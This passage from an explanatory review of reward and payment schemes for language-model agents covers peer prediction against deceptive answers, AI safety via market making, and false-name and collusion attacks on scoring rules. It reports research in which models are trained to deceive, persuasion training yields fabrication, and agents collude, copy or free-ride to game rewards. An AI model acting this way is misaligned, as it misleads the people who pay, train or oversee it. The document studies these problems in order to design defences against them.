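added up over all the other participants and experts. The expert never judges whether an answer is right. The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict the others, including their mistakes, while a misleading one doesn't. If everyone shares a prior, honest and informative answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more on average. Qiu and co-authors extend this approximately to agents with different priors, provided that there are many participants and experts.

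In the training experiment, researchers set aside the correct answers to 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a model as judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

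Qiu and colleagues also found that weak experts were better than strong ones at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. A judge's scores were worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked at a ratio of more than 100. They suggest that a misleading answer hurts a weak expert's predictions much more because a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, while a capable one can work out the answer itself and gains little from reading another.

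But a weak expert isn't enough to guarantee correct answers. The table gives the correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

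With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Correlations with a right-or-wrong result are usually low, and they were much higher when Qiu and colleagues compared average scores across whole subjects. Even then, the correlation varied by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A principal that has a model about as strong as the participants would do better to use it as a judge. All these models are small by current standards, so the results at very large ratios matter most for today's systems. Nobody has yet repeated those results with a leading model as the participant.

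The scores also depend on how the other participants answer. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant scored higher on average by switching to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive.

Like most peer prediction methods, this one assumes that participants answer in parallel. If one participant could read another's answer and repeat it, the expert could use the copy to predict the original almost word for word. Both participants would receive high scores, and a principal that used those scores as a training reward would teach its models to copy.

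## How can arguments and explanations earn credit?

Debaters and AI agents on a shared task mostly contribute text. An argument's value comes from how it changes other people's beliefs, and that change may not appear until someone builds on the argument, as with the first coin flip in Case B. A wrong argument can also change beliefs a lot. A principal that rewards text therefore has to choose whose beliefs to measure and when to measure them.

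### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose two agents each read a document that is right 80% of the time, and there is an even chance that they read the same one. The first agent reports 80% for "yes", and the second agent's document also points to "yes". The right forecast is now 94.1% if the documents are different and still 80% if they are the same. The second agent can't tell which is the case, so its best forecast is 85.7%, which is too low if the documents are different and too high if they are the same. If the first agent had named its document, the second would have known whether to forecast 94.1% or 80%.

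Naming the document improves the second forecast by 0.026 bits, averaged over all possible signals. A market scoring rule credits the second agent with all of that improvement. Because writing an explanation takes time or tokens and earns the first agent nothing, the first agent has no reason to write one.

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) build a general model of this problem. Each expert's evidence is a sum of small pieces that are independent given the answer, and experts have some pieces in common. A forecast alone reveals only the sum. When an expert gives a *rationale*, an explanation of where the belief came from, later experts can see the pieces and ignore those the group has already counted.

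Let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common, and count one expert's evidence as 1 unit. After t experts have reported only forecasts, the group has

t / [1 + (t − 1)ρ]

units of evidence on average. If they all give rationales, it has

1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)^(1+α) + (1 − ρ)^(1+2α) + …,

with one term for each expert. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later experts run out of new material. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

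| Experts | Forecasts only | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Rationales take a group of experts further than any number of forecasts alone could, with two exceptions. When new material runs out fastest, rationales only bring the group to the same point sooner. They add nothing if the experts share all of their evidence or none of it.

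### Paying for explanations through a supervisor

The payment scheme in *Tell Me Why* puts a reader, the supervisor, between the experts and the principal.

1. Experts arrive one at a time and read everything so far. Each sends the supervisor a forecast and may add a rationale, which costs c to write.
2. The supervisor updates its own forecast and reports it to the principal.
3. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor for the accuracy of each of its forecasts, using the logarithmic rule.
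4. Expert t receives a scale factor aₜ times the improvement in the supervisor's score that followed its report.

This alone doesn't produce explanations. A supervisor that trusts an expert adopts its forecast with or without a rationale, so the expert can save the cost of writing one. Srinivasan and colleagues have the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any forecast that comes without a rationale, so an expert that doesn't explain earns nothing. They prove that if aₜ is large enough for the average payment to exceed c, it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for every expert to explain its belief and for everyone to report honestly.

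In the two-document example with rationales, the first report improves the forecast by 0.278 bits on average and the second by 0.091. If writing a rationale costs 0.2 bits, the scale factor must exceed 0.72 for the first expert and 2.2 for the second. The principal therefore pays late experts a higher rate per bit than early ones. With unequal rates, the payments stop cancelling, so the fixed limit on the cost of a market scoring rule no longer applies.

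The result depends on the supervisor ignoring bare forecasts as promised, and on experts believing that it will, even though using one would improve its score. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a language model for this role, partly because nobody would have to pay it. The condition on aₜ also concerns an average over all possible signals, but an expert decides whether to write after seeing its own signal, so one whose evidence barely moves the forecast would still do better not to write.

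A more serious gap is that the scheme checks the forecast much more strictly than the explanation. An agent earns the same for any explanation that leads the supervisor to the same forecast. Suppose the first agent in the example names the wrong document. Its payment doesn't change, but a second agent that read the same document as the first now believes its evidence is new. The second agent moves the forecast to 94.1% when 80% is right, and loses 0.17 bits on average.

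Srinivasan and colleagues propose to fix this by also giving each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores. Their model doesn't cover Case B, but the change would help there too. If the share were a fifth, the first agent would earn 0.2 bits for disclosing its flip once the second agent had used it. However, an early expert whose rationale helped nobody would also get the bonus, because it depends on the supervisor's scores regardless of who improved them. They have not yet tested any version of the scheme.

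### Paying for messages that change a prediction

An older idea, from Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, is to pay an expert each time you change your mind on a yes-or-no question. It applies when you can verify the expert's evidence but the expert may show you only one side of it. An expert who stopped while you were still wrong would miss out on a payment, because showing you the remaining evidence would change your mind once more.

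*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) develops a similar idea into a way of training AI systems. It uses two models, referred to here as the predictor and the trader.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that a human will answer "yes" at the end of the process.
2. The trader writes a message intended to move that estimate as far as possible.
3. The two repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
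4. The human reads all the messages and answers. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to that answer at each step, and the trader for how far each message moved the estimate.

The developers then keep the predictor and discard the trader. In Hubinger's analogy, the trader makes a small bet at the current price and then publishes an argument that changes the price. If it spends 1 unit on Yes at price p and the price rises to p′, its profit is (p′ − p)/p. If it spends 1 unit on No and the price falls to p′, its profit is (p − p′)/(1 − p).

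Suppose the question is whether a program has a serious flaw. The trader first points out that one function doesn't check its input, and then that an earlier function has already checked it. The human reads both messages and puts the probability of a flaw at 10%.

| Predictor | Message | Prediction | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Unchecked input | 20% to 60% | 2.00 |
| Untrained | Checked earlier | 60% to 10% | 1.25 |
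| Trained | Unchecked input | 10% to 10% | 0 |
| Trained | Checked earlier | 10% to 10% | 0 |

Training penalises the predictor for predicting 60%. Once it has learnt to expect the second message, it starts at 10% and stays there after the first message. An argument that the predictor anticipated earns no credit, even if it would alarm a human who read only that argument.

An agent can still earn credit for finding evidence that nobody could have predicted. In Case A, a predictor may anticipate that an agent is about to search, but not which answer the evidence will support, so the forecast stays at 50% until the agent reports. An agent receives no credit for reasoning that a good predictor could have worked out for itself, even if the argument took many tokens and the human needed to read it.

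The untrained rows also show why Hubinger wants the trader to be *myopic*, choosing each message only for the reward at that step. The two messages together earn 3.25, while one message containing both facts would move the prediction from 20% to 10% and earn 0.125. Paul Christiano had found the same weakness in Grace's scheme, where an expert that plans ahead can earn more by releasing its evidence in tiny pieces. But even a myopic trader would send the misleading fact first, because that moves the prediction furthest. This reward disappears only if the predictor expects the correction.

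### Would the predictions settle on the truth?

One commenter on the post objected that market making requires more of the human than debate does. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers, and each message may only make a claim about the sum of two numbers. In a debate, one side states totals for the two halves of the list and the other disputes one of them. Ten such steps narrow the dispute to a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the human has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so building up the total would take about a thousand messages.

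Hubinger replied that messages could quote the predictor. If the predictor says the first half of a list sums to x and the second half to y, the human only has to check that the total is x + y. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, the trader can expose any wrong total for a longer one, so by induction the predictor learns to be right about every list. The commenter answered that the human would be trusting answers nobody had checked, and that arguments could be circular, with two wrong sums each supporting the other. Hubinger thought the human could in principle insist on breaking every question into smaller ones. They agreed that experiments would be useful.

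The same commenter doubted that a correct prediction would be stable, since it leaves the trader with nothing to earn. Suppose the question is how many coins in a large set landed heads, and the human counts each unseen coin as half a head. A trader that reveals one random coin per message moves the estimate by half a head every time, in a direction the predictor can't foresee. This earns more than any strategy the predictor can anticipate, so the trader has no reason to let the prediction become stable. Hubinger answered that such a trader isn't myopic in his sense, because it picks messages for their effect on what the predictor has learnt to expect. He proposed enforcing the right kind of myopia with training constraints and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether these would work.

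Another commenter pointed out that a message might also persuade the human to ignore everything that follows, so later messages could not change the prediction. Debate has this weakness too. Hubinger hopes later traders could expose lies by questioning a saved copy of the model that wrote the earlier message, but he accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true argument.

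### Why a verdict at the end hides who contributed

In two-player debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, have three rounds to persuade the judge and may not concede. If developers trained models on the judge's verdict, all three of the winner's speeches would get the same credit, whether the first or the last settled the question. The loser's speeches would get no credit, even if one of them exposed a real mistake.

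Some debate designs give more detailed verdicts. The judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) rates each debater as correct or incorrect, with a level of confidence, and may decide that both are right or both wrong. These ratings apply only to the debate as a whole. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a separate model rule on every challenge and its rebuttal, after scoring both for logic and ethics. This identifies who won each exchange, but even a well-argued exchange may make no difference to the answer.

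A principal could instead ask the judge for a probability after every speech and, once the truth is known, reward each speech for how much it improved the judge's accuracy, as the supervisor scheme does. A speech that left the judge's probability unchanged would then earn nothing, even if its side won. Market making also gives each message its own reward. Hubinger values this mainly because he expects that detecting whether a model plans ahead at all is easier than measuring how far ahead it plans.

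### Market making with language models

For a course in 2024, Holmes built a small version without the training, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and showed that freely available language models could play both roles.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in which two copies of the same model acted as predictor and trader. The predictor gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability, and the trader argued for the largest possible change. They continued until the predictor had given ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The baseline was the predictor's first answer, given before it had read any argument.

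The tests covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
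| 7 Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| 4 Llama 3 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely among the models behind these averages. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters gained at least 11 points on all five tests, while OpenAI's two open-weight models each lost accuracy on four of them. Most of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, compared with an average of 1 point for the other three. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced the larger gain over its own starting point.

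The predictor could revise its answer up to nine times, while the baseline was a single attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from revising rather than from the trader's arguments. A fairer baseline would let the model revise its answer equally often without a trader.

The experiment also provides little evidence about payment, because Gho and colleagues gave the models their roles through prompts alone, with no profits, budgets or training rewards. Neither an argument in the first round nor a rewording of it in the fifth earned anything. The predictor also had no human's final belief to forecast. The results are evidence that a critic can help some models correct themselves, but they don't test Hubinger's incentives.

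### When persuasion pays better than the truth

Rewarding a model for changing beliefs can teach it to persuade by any means. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more persuasive to one other model. The Llama model also became more persuasive to models from two other families not used in its training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training on belief change alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour. This included fabrication, which such a reward treats the same as a persuasive fact. Combining guidance about acceptable strategies, a stronger starting model and a reward that accounted for the strategy used could make models both better behaved and more persuasive.

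An agent can mislead without inventing anything. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a fact that would raise this estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. The table gives the seller's payment in bits under the logarithmic rule.

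| What the principal pays for | Fact alone | Fact and context |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own estimate of the value, right after reading | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy once the outcome is known (average) | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A seller that is paid immediately will leave out the context. If its payment depends on the outcome, it expects to lose by leaving it out, because it knows the real chance is 20% and the buyer will say 40% without the context.

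If there is no outcome to score messages against, the judgment of a reader who ends up knowing the context can replace it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that agents add messages in turn until nobody expects to gain by adding another. The evaluator then estimates each message's value, given everything it has read since. If a second agent supplies the missing context, the first agent's fact earns −0.07 bits and the context earns 0.13 bits.

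This works only if the evaluator understands the later messages, and the evidence on weak judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* report differing findings, as their titles indicate. Strict rules of evidence may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge of a mathematical debate must ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the first debater's original answer was correct. The judge must also count an answer as wrong if it relies on an advanced published result without proving it, since the debater may have made the result up.

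Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if all the agents have the same knowledge, the first one gives the most valuable message that no later agent can profitably rebut. The others then stay silent, so the first agent earns the whole reward. But a correct message can cost too much to defend. In their example, a misleading, low-cost rebuttal would discredit the right answer, and answering that rebuttal would cost 100 when the right choice is worth only 1. The first agent therefore withholds the right answer, and the evaluator makes the wrong choice.

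## What happens when agents copy each other, split their identity or collude?

The schemes so far assume that each agent is a separate participant acting to increase its own payment. That assumption is less reliable for software than for people. One operator can run a hundred copies of a model and register each under a different name. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and they can coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

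A principal that runs all the agents knows which accounts belong together, so false names are mainly a problem in open markets. Shared mistakes can occur in either setting.

### One agent under several names

Under a market scoring rule, splitting a move between two names earns nothing extra. An agent that moves the forecast from 50% to 65% under one name and from 65% to 80% under another receives

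log(0.65/0.5) + log(0.8/0.65) = log(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits

if the answer is "yes", exactly as it would for a single move.

But an agent with two accounts also gets two turns. It can mislead others under the first and correct the forecast under the second, which is the kind of bluffing that limiting each agent to one report is supposed to prevent. If every account starts with the same amount of play money, the agent gets a second budget too.

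Shapley payments reward agents for using false names. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and each get half the credit. If one of them registers a copy under another name, that seller holds two of the three accounts and gets 2/3 of the credit. With m accounts against one honest rival, the seller gets m/(m + 1), whether it found the evidence or copied it.

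Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that when contributions are substitutes, adding one copy never lowers a player's total Shapley payment. A copy earns credit only in groups that don't already contain the original. Those groups tend to be small, and substitutes add most to small groups. In the paper's three-player example, a player adds 3 alone, 2 on average to one other player and 1 to both others. Its Shapley value is the simple average of these numbers, 2. After it copies itself once, the weights change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its total payment rises to 7/3.

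The Banzhaf value averages an agent's added value over all possible groups instead of all orders of arrival. If an agent adds one copy of itself, the total Banzhaf payment to the agent and its copy is the same as before, while adding two copies reduces the total by a quarter. The drawback is that Banzhaf payments may not add up to what the information is worth.

Agents can also gain by dividing evidence instead of duplicating it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data is worth 1 when combined and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and each half is useless without the other, all three accounts are indispensable. Each account then gets 1/3, so the provider that split its data collects 2/3.

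An agent could do this even with the single coin flip it holds in Case B. It flips another coin, reports the result under one name, and reports under a second name whether the two flips match. Nobody can recover the original flip without both reports. The table shows the agent's payment in bits when it uses one name and when it uses two.

| Scheme | Copying: same evidence as one rival (Case A) | Dividing: one flip in two parts (Case B) |
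|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule, same place in the order | no change | no change |
| Marginal contribution | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.139, then 0.185 | 0.50, then 0.67 |

Marginal-contribution payments are safe against duplication but not against division, because removing either half of the flip destroys the whole answer.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay every account that appears its exact Shapley value and remove the gain from using false names. A principal can make false names unprofitable by charging for accounts. In Case B, a fee of one sixth of a bit per extra account would be enough, but honest newcomers would also have to pay it.

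Another defence is to group similar contributions and calculate Shapley values for the groups. Burnat and Davidson tested this in a simulated market with eight data providers. A provider that spread duplicates over several accounts raised its payment by 74% under ordinary Shapley values. With grouping, it earned 4% less than it would have honestly. But a provider that divided its data among three accounts without duplicating anything gained 60%, and grouping didn't help because the pieces didn't resemble one another. Loosening the similarity test merged honest providers' data and raised that provider's gain to 84%. The right threshold also depended on the data. For near-duplicates, the defence worked on images at a similarity of 0.90 or above, but it failed on news articles at 0.95.

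Even with perfect grouping, the principal must still divide each group's credit. If it gives every account in the group an equal share, the cheat again gets m/(m + 1).

### False names in a betting pool

A parimutuel pool pays winners in proportion to their stakes, so dividing a stake among several names doesn't change the total payout. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (2018), study an idealised pool in which each agent gives a proxy its belief and its maximum stake. The proxies move the money to the side with the better expected return until no proxy can do better by switching.

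Suppose four agents assign "yes" probabilities of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and have stakes of 1, 1, 3 and 6. The price of a Yes share, which pays 1 if the answer is yes, settles at 0.60. The first two agents spend everything on No, and the fourth buys ten Yes shares for 6. The third is indifferent at that price and puts 2 units on No, which brings the number of No shares to ten as well.

Freeman and Pennock prove that this pool has six properties:

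- The principal never gains or loses money.
- Splitting a stake among false names earns nothing.
- An honest agent never expects to lose by taking part.
- Payments don't depend on who the agents are.
- No further bet could benefit one agent without harming another.
- No agent would prefer another's position that it could afford.

Under a mild condition on the reports, no other mechanism has all six. But the pool doesn't always reward honesty. If three agents stake 1 each and believe 40%, 66.7% and 80%, the price is 66.7% and the middle agent expects no profit. By claiming to believe 60%, it lowers the price to 60% and buys 5/6 of a Yes share, which it values at 0.56, for 0.50.

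Such opportunities disappear as the number of agents grows. Freeman and Pennock checked this with forecasts of 1,643 American football matches, each with between 64 and 1,574 forecasters. The original contest had no stakes, so they generated some. When stakes were distributed about as unequally as wealth, 0.07% of the agents they checked could gain by lying, and those agents' stakes averaged 119 times the mean. When stakes were equal, they found no profitable lies. But in random samples of ten forecasters, about 10% could gain, and a group of AI agents on a shared task is more likely to have ten members than a thousand. Freeman and Pennock assumed that the liar knows everybody else's report, so their figures overstate the danger when reports are private.

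The proofs also assume that beliefs are fixed, so they don't cover an operator that places a small misleading bet under one name, waits for others to follow it, and then bets heavily under another.

### Agreeing on a report in advance

Agents with separate owners can also collude. Suppose a principal pays two agents separately under a quadratic rule. An agent that forecasts "yes" with probability p receives 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is "yes" and 1 − p² if it is "no". One agent believes the probability of "yes" is 60%, and the other believes it is 90%.

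| Reports | Total payment if "yes" | Total payment if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% (honest) | 1.830 | 0.830 |
| 75% and 75% (agreed) | 1.875 | 0.875 |

If both agents report 75%, together they gain 0.045 whatever the answer, and they can share it so that both are better off. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) calls this arbitrage and proves that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question allows it whenever the agents disagree. Under the quadratic rule, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement. Agents at 20% and 80% would together gain 0.18 by both reporting 50%, and it would look to the principal as if neither had found anything.

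Agents may collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what an honest report would have earned, submits the average forecast on everyone's behalf and keeps the difference. The portal needs no information of its own about the question. A program that manages several AI agents could do the same.

Market scoring rules are harder to exploit. If the colluders report one after another, their payments telescope, so the total depends only on the forecast before their first report and the forecast in their last. Chun and Shachter show that arbitrage becomes possible again if outsiders report before each colluder and don't react to the colluders' reports. They acknowledge that these conditions are strong, and agents that read one another's work would usually violate the second.

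Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020), propose several remedies. The first is strictly proper. With n agents, let D be the sum of all their reports minus n/2. Agent i, which reports pᵢ, receives

Dᵏ + k(x − pᵢ)Dᵏ⁻¹,

where x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and k is an even number. A group's total payment then depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising the sum increases the payment under "yes" and reduces it under "no", so no change is a sure gain.

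The proof requires every report to lie between ε and 1 − ε, and k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). For five agents with reports between 10% and 90%, k must exceed 35. Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could then reach about 10 trillion units. Scaling the payments down would leave agents with almost nothing at stake whenever the average forecast was near 50%.

Their other rules are more practical but give weaker reasons for honesty. One rule pays 1 to each agent whose report is on the right side of 50% and nothing to the rest. This is the V-shaped rule again, so agents have no reason to report how sure they are. Another pays every agent the score of the median report, so an agent that found nothing earns as much as the one that did the work. Adding a small fraction of the median payment to the first rule still prevents arbitrage. Lying then never raises an agent's expected payment, and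 every lie lowers it for some reports by the others.

Freeman and colleagues left open whether a strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage without restricting reports. Neyman and Roughgarden found one in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021). For two agents, the rule can pay each its own quadratic score minus the other's, so the two payments always sum to zero. With more agents, it instead subtracts a multiple of the score of the others' average forecast and adds a term that depends on that average.

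This rules out guaranteed gains but not gains on average. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, several agents all believe the probability is 50% but report 100%. With three agents, each expects to earn 1.5 units more than it would by reporting honestly. Software that maximises its average payment doesn't need a guaranteed gain to collude, and the principal would receive three forecasts of 100% from agents that know nothing. The rule also makes each agent's payment depend on what the others report, which is risky when early agents can influence later ones.

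### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies can weaken a forecast even when they are all honest. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a market with a logarithmic market maker. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question, and each saw the current price. Each question had one correct answer and one wrong one, often a common misconception.

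The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean that one copy's mistakes revealed nothing about another's. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters. For N agents with error correlation ρ, it is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which gives 1.4 for these ten. However many copies the operator adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, or 1.43. The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

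Much of the similarity came from preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers that its developers' data mark as better. For one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy.

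The agents followed a fixed betting formula, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to payment. Questions about misconceptions may also exaggerate how alike the models are. But other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges amounted to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models making live trading calls shared errors and tended to expect prices to rise.

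*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. This higher figure needs more caution because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters every model's error. By that measure, even the two agents in Case A, whose signals are independent given the answer, would have a correlation of 0.64. The Llama study avoids this problem by counting only whether each answer was right or wrong.

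Correlated errors greatly reduce what a later report adds. Suppose the two agents in Case A are still each right 80% of the time, but their mistakes tend to coincide. The last column gives the second agent's average payment under a market scoring rule if that agent wrongly treats its signal as independent.

| Error correlation | Correct forecast if both signals are positive | Information the second report can add | Second agent's payment if it assumes independence |
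|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 0.182 bits | 0.182 bits |
| 0.40 | 87.1% | 0.082 bits | 0.043 bits |
| 0.70 | 83.2% | 0.035 bits | −0.061 bits |

When the errors in two reports have a correlation of 0.70, the second report is worth about a fifth of what it would be if the errors were independent. An agent that ignores the correlation moves the forecast to 94.1% when it should stop at 83.2%, and on average it loses from this mistake. It could learn to correct for the correlation from many questions with known answers, but it can't measure the correlation from a single question.

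The first copy to report would still earn 0.278 bits, so copies have a strong reason to report quickly and little reason to run a second search. The damage is greater in the self-resolving market, because its guarantee of honesty in Case A requires six later agents with independent signals. Any number of copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to at most 1.43 independent forecasters. At 0.40, the correlation for different model families, the limit is 2.5.

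## What do experiments with language-model agents show?

Agents can learn to leave the work to others even when the reward doesn't penalize effort. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system called ReMA, in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. The two take turns, and each can read everything written so far. At the end, every turn receives the same reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

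After training, the solver often left its turn blank or summarised what the planner had just written. Zhang and colleagues call this a "lazy agent". They measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

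Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn of the short one gets about three times the reinforcement. Conversations with blank replies tend to be short, so training favours blank replies. Dividing by a smaller number also makes penalties larger, so the formula penalises short failures more than long ones, not less, as Zhang and colleagues claim. Their explanation therefore works only for conversations that end in a right answer.

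This is not quite free-riding in the economic sense, because the planner and the solver were the same model under different instructions, and the solver saved nothing by doing less work.

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by the number of turns, rewards each turn for its influence on the next one, and lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. The influence reward compares the probability of the next turn with and without the current one, and averages the result over similar turns in other attempts so that it depends less on the exact wording. In Case B, where the answer depends on two private coin flips, the influence reward would credit the first agent as soon as the second agent used the first agent's flip. It would also credit a false report of the flip, so Dr. MAMR still needs the reward for a correct final answer.

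The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Planner and solver, ReMA training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Planner and solver, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one with ReMA training and better with the remedy. On OlympiadBench, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 45.3% without the influence reward, and 47.9% with the division restored. Because both changes lowered accuracy, the division was probably not the only cause of the laziness.

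### Rewarding each turn for what it adds

A developer could instead reward each turn for how much closer it brings the group to the right answer. Suppose a separate model, the reader, gives the correct answer probability Pₜ after reading the first t turns. Turn t then receives

log Pₜ − log Pₜ₋₁.

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, with turns in place of trades. The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total reward for a long transcript is no greater than for a short one that leaves the reader with the same belief.

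Here, the agent writes text and the reader turns it into a forecast. An agent that is 80% sure of an answer still earns the most on average by leaving the reader 80% sure, but it may not be able to. In Case A, suppose a cautious reader moves only from 50% to 65% after an agent reports its signal, and reaches 80% when another agent repeats the report. The finder earns 0.20 bits on average and the copier earns 0.08, although the copier added no evidence. If the reader were overconfident, the copier would lose on average. The reward therefore discourages copying only if the reader gives the first report its full weight.

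The information reward of Chen, Lin and colleagues, described at the start, is close to this rule but uses exact probabilities instead of a reader's estimates.

Dr. MAMR uses a cruder version for restarts, in which the solver discards its earlier work. Training compares the log-probability of the final answer with and without that work visible. The restart gets a reward of +1 if hiding the work makes a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The size of the change doesn't affect the reward. Without restarts, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 52.3% to 50.6%, a smaller drop than from removing either of the other parts.

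### Why a training reward differs from a payment

A training reward costs the developer no money, so every agent can receive a reward equal to the full value of the final answer. People who share a fixed bonus each get only part of the value they create, which is one reason they free-ride.

Training also responds to differences in reward between the things an agent might write, so amounts that the agent can't affect cancel out on average. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that subtracting any such amount leaves the average direction of training unchanged. A shared final reward therefore already pushes each agent, on average, towards what helps the group.

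The next table applies this to the two test cases, giving the average number of bits an agent gains by speaking instead of staying quiet. In Case B, the agent reports its flip first, and the other agent reports the second flip whether or not the first agent speaks. In Case A, the agent repeats another agent's signal, and the reader recognises the repetition.

| Training reward | Reporting the first flip (Case B) | Copying a signal (Case A) |
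|---|---|---|
| Each turn's improvement | 0 | 0 |
| Shared final score | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.14 |

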